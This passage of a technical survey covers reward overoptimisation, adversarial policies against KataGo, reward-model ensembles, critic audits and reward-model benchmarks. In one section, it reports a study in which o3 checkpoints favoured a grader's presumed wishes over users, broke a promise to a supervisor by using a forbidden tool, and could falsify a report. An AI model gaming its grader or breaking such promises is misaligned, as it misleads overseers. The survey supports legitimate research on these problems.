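AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, no longer trained on human games. Bertsekas describes it as a fairly straightforward form of approximate policy iteration with tree search and a single network for moves and values. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns in much the same way and plays far better than any human under normal conditions. Its training data come mostly from games between strong programs, so they rarely include some positions that an unusual opponent could create.

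In the 2023 paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find such positions. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and received a reward only for winning. During its own tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

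An early adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too soon, while the scoring rules used in the experiment still gave the adversary more points. A simple restriction on when KataGo may pass stopped this attack.

The next adversary exposed a real misjudgement. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network continues to rate the ring as safe and predicts an easy win until capture is nearly unavoidable. Losing so many stones usually decides the game.

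This adversary won every test game when KataGo played without search, and more than 97 per cent when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. More search helped KataGo, but the search relied on a network that evaluated the ring incorrectly across many positions.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It wins by exploiting a specific weakness in its opponent, which human experts have also learned to exploit without a computer's help. The attack sometimes works against other strong programs that the adversary never trained against, so the weakness is not limited to one set of weights.

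An error confined to such rare positions hardly affects the average over ordinary games, and random tests would usually miss it. An opponent that steers games toward these positions makes them common, which is the change a coverage coefficient measures.

### Defences and new attacks

Go should be a favourable setting for a defence, because the rules are fixed, the programs are extremely strong and developers can generate unlimited games. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in the 2024 paper *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* For each, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

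| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-built positions with rings to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Training had corrected the network's errors on the examples used, without giving it a general rule for judging these groups.

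The transformer had a similar vulnerability even though it can relate distant points on the board directly. This also casts doubt on the simple explanation that the weakness arises because convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which could make it hard to follow a ring around the board.

A win rate of 91 per cent shows that a search by a determined opponent can find large errors that ordinary testing misses. It does not mean that the network is wrong about 91 per cent of positions, or that ordinary players would notice a problem. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because a different adversary or longer training might still succeed.

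### What games leave out

In all these experiments, the reward itself was correct, because simple code could count the cleared lines or determine the winner. The errors were in the programs' estimates of which boards would lead to cleared lines or captured stones. When the adversary beat KataGo, the final score showed that the network's estimate had been wrong.

Unlike a game, a chatbot conversation does not end with a score set by the rules. If the reward model overrates a persuasive but false answer, continuing the conversation to its end provides no such score to check it against, and a deeper search for high-scoring answers may find more errors like it. The policy being trained can also act as the adversary, because it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Experiments with games can show how errors in predicting a known reward affect behaviour, but not how often a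 learned reward is wrong or whether anyone would notice.

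## Experiments in which the true reward is known

A conversation has no final score, so researchers use a large reward model's scores as the true reward and train smaller reward models to imitate them. Since the large model can score any response, researchers can measure how much true reward a policy gains or loses by optimizing the score from an imperfect imitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design for language models.

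### The gold-reward design

The large model's score is the gold reward, and each smaller model is a proxy. Gao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project scored both responses, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of which served as a test set.
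3. Proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the comparisons.
4. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy, while the researchers tracked the gold score.

The gold scores were shifted so that the initial policy averaged 0, and rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. During optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This matches the trade-off in the earlier regret bounds for best-of-N.

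One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 responses, the highest was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

### Fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. After trying various formulas, they found that these fit the gold score well:

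best-of-N: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

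Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N, with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd. The following table uses invented coefficients:

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N, better proxy | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
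| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.15 | 106 | 1.55 |

In the first row, the gold score peaks at N ≈ 1,400 and would fall to 1.16 at 60,000 responses. With the better proxy, it peaks at N ≈ 2 × 10¹¹, which is more responses than anyone would draw in practice.

β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for all proxy sizes. The effect of data was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but more data helped beyond that point. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

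A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

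Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, on average half as fast as the proxy score.

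They also calculate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimisation. With k equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, βd ln k. In the last row of the table, four stages would add about 2.1 points at the old peak. They did not test the assumption behind this calculation, that α and β stay the same in every stage.

### Other training methods and rewards

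Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods still overoptimise, and that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

Scores based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, can produce the same pattern. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), on medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

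The gold score does not always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which uses two gold models from different families, it levelled off. However, 41 to 66 per cent of the final increase in the proxy score was not matched by an increase in the gold score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should make those mistakes harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxies, which learned from the same data with different random seeds. The researchers compared three ways of combining their scores:

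- **Mean:** take the average score.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance between the members.

Suppose four of the five ensemble members give a bad response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good response 1.8. The bad response has the higher mean, 2 versus 1.8. Its score falls to 1 under the worst-case method and to 0 if we subtract half the variance from the mean, so both methods rank the good response higher.

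To imitate disagreement between human raters, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25 per cent of the labels reversed. With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-12,500, the ensembles improved on a single proxy's final gold score by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and by up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Best-of-N did not overoptimise the two conservative methods, but it did overoptimise the ensemble mean when the labels were noisy.

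Under reinforcement learning, the conservative methods reduced overoptimisation, and preventing it required only a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

However, all five proxies started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this matters, using real preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Yet on two of the tasks, a pair of reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

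For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often best-of-N with the largest reward models beat the starting policy:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The winners were determined by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors. Ensembles also did better when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, but its judgments showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning.

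Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining failed when all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning on general questions, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes highly. Neither taking the lowest score nor subtracting the variance helps when all the members agree on a score that is too high.

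A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how strongly shared errors limit an ensemble. If m members are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation η, the ensemble is worth

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent members. With η = 0.5, five members are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that adding correlated judges adds votes without adding a matching amount of information.

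*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the gold reward if the two are close on average over the base model's responses, and derives a convergence rate for ensembles. But averaging brings an ensemble closer to the gold reward only by cancelling errors that its members do not share. Measuring the correlation between members' errors on ordinary responses may also underestimate it on optimised ones, because optimisation favours responses that all the members overrate.

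### A limit on what comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response eligible with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and then selects an eligible response. If its policy has a KL divergence of at most K from a base policy that ignores rewards, its average gain over the base policy is at most

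σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M.

A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity f under a new policy by the KL divergence K plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the base policy. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive t. The base policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so if the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain in average reward is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ.

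The number of comparisons limits the possible gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are eligible on average. All other responses have an average reward equal to the mean, so choosing them gains nothing. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of the eligible rewards in the data, where rewards are measured from the mean and the maximum is counted as zero if none is positive. By a similar calculation, this is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

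With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data limit is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent. Doubling the limit from 3.77 would take about 10¹² comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond 13.3 cannot raise the limit further.

Aouad and colleagues also show that with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The limit levels off as K grows and never falls, because it applies to the best possible use of the data. A policy that maximises an ordinary proxy can do worse.

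The assumption of independent rewards is severe because it means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas developers train reward models to generalise to new responses. The probability p has to represent all such generalisation, and the theorem gives no way to measure p for a real model.

### Testing the logarithmic law

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons between 600 and 300,000, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten such peaks. The table shows the results for the smallest proxy without label noise, where R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains:

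| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and a straight line in ln M matches √(ln M) to within about 2 per cent of its total rise. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two fits for this proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

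For the two larger proxies without label noise, the tests favoured √(ln M) over ln M, but the differences in R² were small. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy under a second optimisation method, R² was 0.970 for √(ln M) and 0.963 for ln M. A much wider range of data would separate the formulas better. If both matched the results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data would add 85 per cent of the rise between those two points under √(ln M) and 111 per cent under ln M.

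The experiment also differs from the theory in some ways. Gold scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were not normally distributed. The researchers used the gold reward to choose the best N, which a developer could not do in practice. They also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

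The proxies described so far output a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that write their verdict in words. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It then labelled other pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

"Answer-only" judges learned to give an immediate verdict by imitating the gold labels. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size.

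Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies that write stories. In each round, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge's preference between them determined the update. They compared the two kinds of judge in eight combinations of judge size and policy size. In seven, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak under the gold model. The average difference over all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons.

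More training could also make a thinking judge less useful. A version of the 4-billion-parameter judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3 per cent of the time. Agreement on a fixed set of human stories does not show where a judge errs on the stories that a changing policy writes. Making the judge larger generally produced a better policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

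The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so the experiment does not show that reasoning makes judges worse. The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks, it chose the answer-only side 42 times, which is too close to half to show which side's stories were better.

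A high gold score did not guarantee varied stories either. In one combination, 94 per cent of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak opened with the same line.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The true reward can be measured in these experiments because it is defined as the gold model's score, but people might disagree with that score. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the best of 30,000 responses to a riddle described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave this response 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole answer counted as an improvement.

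Gold-reward experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. They do not measure the gap between human raters' choices and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their study. If the gold model and the proxy share a bias, optimisation can exploit it while both scores rise, and the measured overoptimisation will be too small. A developer therefore cannot use the fitted coefficients to work out how much optimisation would best satisfy human preferences.

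Gao and colleagues also assumed that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas may not hold for policies that can do so.

### Policies that follow the grader

A more capable model may form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

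When a grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users. To tell these aims apart, the researchers changed what the model believed the grader and users preferred. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies adopt the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences above the users'. The documents described only preferences, not the behaviour of AI models, so the copies had no example to imitate.

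Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any new belief. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller, with mixed evidence, on the other two.

The researchers then set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although using it was the way to complete the assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

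| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was therefore most honest when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished by any means and the grader wanted honesty. Its rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it learned from any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

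If a policy acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, a good test score is weak evidence of how it will behave when the grader is absent or wrong. It may also find the grader's errors by reasoning instead of trial and error, and curves fitted to weaker policies could then underestimate how quickly overoptimisation begins. Højmark and colleagues did not measure this speed. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

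## Audits of trained critics, reward models and judges

In gold-reward experiments, researchers know the true reward because they chose it, but audits of the evaluators used in real training need some other reference. A critic predicts how much reward the current policy will go on to collect, so auditors can check the prediction by running the policy many times from the same point. Reward models and judges have no such check, so auditors compare them with labelled examples or look at the policies they help to train.

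### Estimating the true value of an unfinished response

Most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. A language model's state is just the prompt and the text so far, so it can resume from any point. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this to estimate values without a critic:

1. Stop a response partway.
2. Let the policy complete it K times, independently.
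3. Average the rewards of the K completions.

On mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is the share of completions that succeed. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased for any K, but a small K makes it noisy. If the true chance of success is p, the typical random error is √(p(1 − p)/K). It is largest at p = 0.5:

| K | Typical error at p = 0.5 | Mean squared error that a perfect critic would seem to have |
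|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.0125 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many completions, so careful audits need a lot of compute. One 2026 audit, described below, tested 64 responses at 19 points each, with 128 to 256 completions per point. That is between 156,000 and 311,000 completions of up to 8,192 tokens each. Generating 311,000 completions at full length would take about six days at 5,000 tokens per second, the top speed that Kazemnejad and colleagues quote for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

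Kazemnejad and colleagues compared Monte Carlo value estimates with the critic in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic's predictions were often far off, and it barely beat random choice at ranking alternative next steps. Replacing the critic with the Monte Carlo estimates produced better policies on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took longer, but the new method matched the peak results of the other methods up to three times faster.

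A Monte Carlo value measures the policy's chance of success, not whether the latest step is correct. A wrong step has a high value if the policy usually recovers from it. This may partly explain why Monte Carlo labels for individual reasoning steps are often worse than human ones, a finding cited in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Critics that stay flat where true values jump

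Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the large audit mentioned above in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They audited critics that PPO had trained for mathematical reasoning. The chance of success often changed sharply within a response, for example from one reasoning step to the next, but the critics' predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. During training, the critics got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but their predictions varied less and less within each response.

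One cause lies in the training target. With a single reward R at the end and no discounting, PPO trains the critic to predict R at every token. If the predictions for one response are v₁, v₂ and so on, with mean v̄, then

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss. Suppose a response starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, a good step halfway through raises that chance to 80 per cent, and the response succeeds. A critic that predicts 0.5 and then 0.8 has a loss of 0.145 on this response, while one that predicts 0.65 throughout has a loss of 0.1225.

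Across all responses, the true values still have a lower loss than a flat critic. If the other half of the responses take a bad step that lowers their chance to 20 per cent, the true values have an average loss of 0.205, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 everywhere. A critic could predict 0.65 from the start of the good responses only if it knew which step was coming. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss would therefore give the true values. The variance penalty matters because each response gives only one outcome, and training sees few responses to each prompt.

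Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same update because their states contain almost the same text, so thousands of tokens repeat the same evidence. AlphaGo's developers had the same problem with positions from a single game, and solved it by training on one position per game.

The researchers trained critics on a maze with slippery ice to see whether flattening depends on the size of the problem. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for falling into a hole or running out of time, so the true value of a cell is the chance of reaching the goal from there. As the maze grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. The training settings stayed the same, so part of this effect may reflect too little training for the larger mazes.

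Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95 per cent in long responses. This reduced the mean squared error in the pattern of values within a response by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at the three points. The policies improved too. The following table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter policy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

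| Where the critic is trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (standard PPO) | 37.6% |
| Three random points | 36.6% |
| 20, 50 and 80 per cent | 44.7% |
| 30, 60 and 90 per cent | 45.6% |

For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gain was smaller, from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent. The two proposed causes are probably not the whole explanation, because using three random points did not help, even though it also limits the variance penalty to three predictions and the points rarely lie close together in a long response.

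### Critics that learn only the prompt's average

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with a much simpler predictor, the average reward of all sampled responses to the same prompt. GRPO, which has no critic, uses this average as its baseline. The test covered about 5,000 unfinished responses to 1,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept the policy fixed while they trained the critic, so the values it was learning to predict did not change.

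| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Prompt average | 0.164 |
| Critic, on data it had not trained on | 0.161 |
| Critic, on its own training data | 0.152 |
| Grouping responses by the numbers they contain | 0.136 |

The critic's predictions stayed close to the prompt average. Such a critic can separate easy problems from hard ones, but it provides almost no information about which steps helped, and it requires training a second large network.

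Each reference value came from only 20 completions, so even a perfect critic would appear to have an error of about 0.09 at states with a 50 per cent chance of success. Part of every figure in the table is therefore noise. The method behind the better result in the last row averages the rewards of responses that have produced the same numbers so far. It relies on the problems being mathematical, and on science questions its error was 0.217, against 0.215 for the prompt average.

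### A critic that can consult other attempts

A critic must more or less solve a problem itself to predict whether an unfinished solution will succeed. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made this easier by giving the critic information that the policy did not receive. The critic saw two other responses to the same prompt, normally one that succeeded and one that failed, labelled as such. If every other attempt had failed, it also saw the correct answer.

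They compared the two kinds of critic with references based on 256 completions. Pairwise accuracy is how often a critic gives a higher value to a response that later succeeded than to one that later failed. At the last position tested:

| | Standard critic | Critic with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 78% | 94% |
| Mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The noise in the references adds at most 0.001 to the squared errors, so it cannot explain the difference. The standard critic's error generally grew toward the end of a response, where the outcome should be easier to predict. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the extra information also raised the policy's average accuracy to 50.3 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for standard PPO. Without the labels, accuracy fell to 44.1 per cent.

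The prompt already determines the correct answer, and a fixed policy writes each response independently, so seeing the other attempts would not improve a perfect critic's predictions. The improvement over the standard critic therefore comes from reducing its approximation error, although Liang and colleagues attribute the standard critic's disadvantage to missing information. Some approximation error remains even when the critic sees the other attempts. For the most common kinds of reasoning step, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in value rose only from about 0 to 0.2.

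### When a bad critic changes what the policy learns

With errors this large, it may seem surprising that PPO works at all. The reason is that PPO uses the critic as a baseline. After each response, training makes the chosen tokens more likely if the reward was higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was lower. Suppose a policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and A earns 1 while B earns 0. The table shows how strongly each choice pushes the policy toward A:

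| Baseline | Push after choosing A | Push after choosing B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |

The average update is the same whatever the baseline. Raising the baseline by b changes the average by b times the total change in the tokens' probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. With the correct baseline, every sample gives the right update, but with a baseline of 10, it takes about 360 samples for the random error in the average to shrink to the size of the update itself.

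The argument fails in three situations:

- **Bootstrapping.** PPO has a parameter λ, much like the one in TD(λ). At λ = 1 without discounting, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the baseline. At lower settings, the critic's estimate for the next state partly replaces the actual reward. That estimate depends on the chosen token, so its errors no longer cancel. If the critic overrates the state after B by enough, training favours B however many samples it uses.
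- **Clipping and reuse.** PPO can make several updates from one batch and clips those that would change a token's probability too much. As Li and colleagues point out, critic errors can change which updates it clips, so the cancellation no longer holds exactly.
- **A baseline that depends on the choice.** Liang and colleagues' critic never receives the response under evaluation as one of its examples, because its baseline could then depend on tokens the policy had yet to choose.

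Li et al. and Liang et al. both trained their policies with λ = 1, so the poor critics in their experiments mainly made learning less efficient.

Yang and colleagues report that methods without a critic now dominate language-model training, although some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. Using a group average as the baseline requires several attempts at the same task, which can take too much computing. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on computer terminal tasks, some with more than 300 steps. One batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computing in isolated environments, so the model made one attempt per task and the critic was the only baseline. The trained model solved 64.0 per cent of the tasks in a separate benchmark, up from 49.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo audits are also harder for such tasks,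 because restarting an attempt partway through requires restoring the state of the whole computer as well as the text.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A reward model does not predict an event that auditors can wait for, so they usually test whether it prefers responses that someone has labelled as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built one of the harder tests. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains:

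- **Factuality:** noticing invented facts and other errors.
- **Precise instructions:** checking constraints such as "answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics:** recognising the correct solution.
- **Safety:** recognising when a model should comply and when it should refuse.
- **Focus:** preferring answers that address the question.
- **Ties:** treating equally good answers alike, for example different colours of the rainbow, while still preferring them to wrong ones.

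In every RewardBench 2 domain except ties, the evaluator must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. An evaluator that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly would find the good response among four only 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

Malik and colleagues published these scores in 2025, before the release of today's strongest models:

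| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

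An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat both general-purpose models on average, but in mathematics it was well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small differences mean little in the smaller domains. The precise instructions domain, for example, has 160 prompts, so a score of 66 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. The labels also vary in quality. Simple programs can check whether an answer avoids the letter u, but each factuality label relies on agreement between two language models. If both made the same mistake, an evaluator that avoided it would be marked wrong.

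Scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests written guidance for judges, leaves out the ties domain and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop the guidance.

According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), other benchmarks include RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios; AceMath-RewardBench, which tests whether models recognize correct solutions at several levels of difficulty; and CriticBench, which evaluates written critiques instead of preferences.

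A reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The scores were useful but not sufficient for predicting reinforcement learning results, which could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

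### Length, style and self-preference

An ordinary test set can hide a model's bias towards a feature, such as length, that usually accompanies quality. If the longer response is better in 70 per cent of the test pairs, a program that simply picks the response with more words is right 70 per cent of the time. A better test varies style separately from content. RM-Bench does this by checking whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and whether differences in style cause errors.

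Optimisation can also reveal a bias. In ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, it revealed that every reward model favoured longer summaries and more lists. Judges can favour a position, such as the first answer. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the four responses, which stops any position bias from systematically helping or hurting the correct one but does not remove the bias from the judge.

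Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models, is harder to establish because a model's own answers may be better. Testing for it requires a separate measure of quality. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge preferred policies trained by judges of its own kind, while a different language model showed no clear preference. This hints at self-preference, but two judges can also disagree for other reasons.

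### Accuracy on a policy that keeps moving

Even an unbiased test set measures a reward model's accuracy only on responses like those it contains, and training the policy changes the responses it writes. Suppose that quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. The initial policy mostly writes fewer than 200 words, so the model learns that longer is better. Once the policy writes 400-word responses, the best line for them slopes down. Collecting more comparisons from the initial policy would not correct the model's upward slope.

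Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that if no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly, the best one for the initial policy is generally not the best for a later policy, however much data there is. To correct for this without collecting new labels, they retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. Each comparison's weight is the probability of its pair of responses under the current policy divided by the pair's probability under the initial policy.

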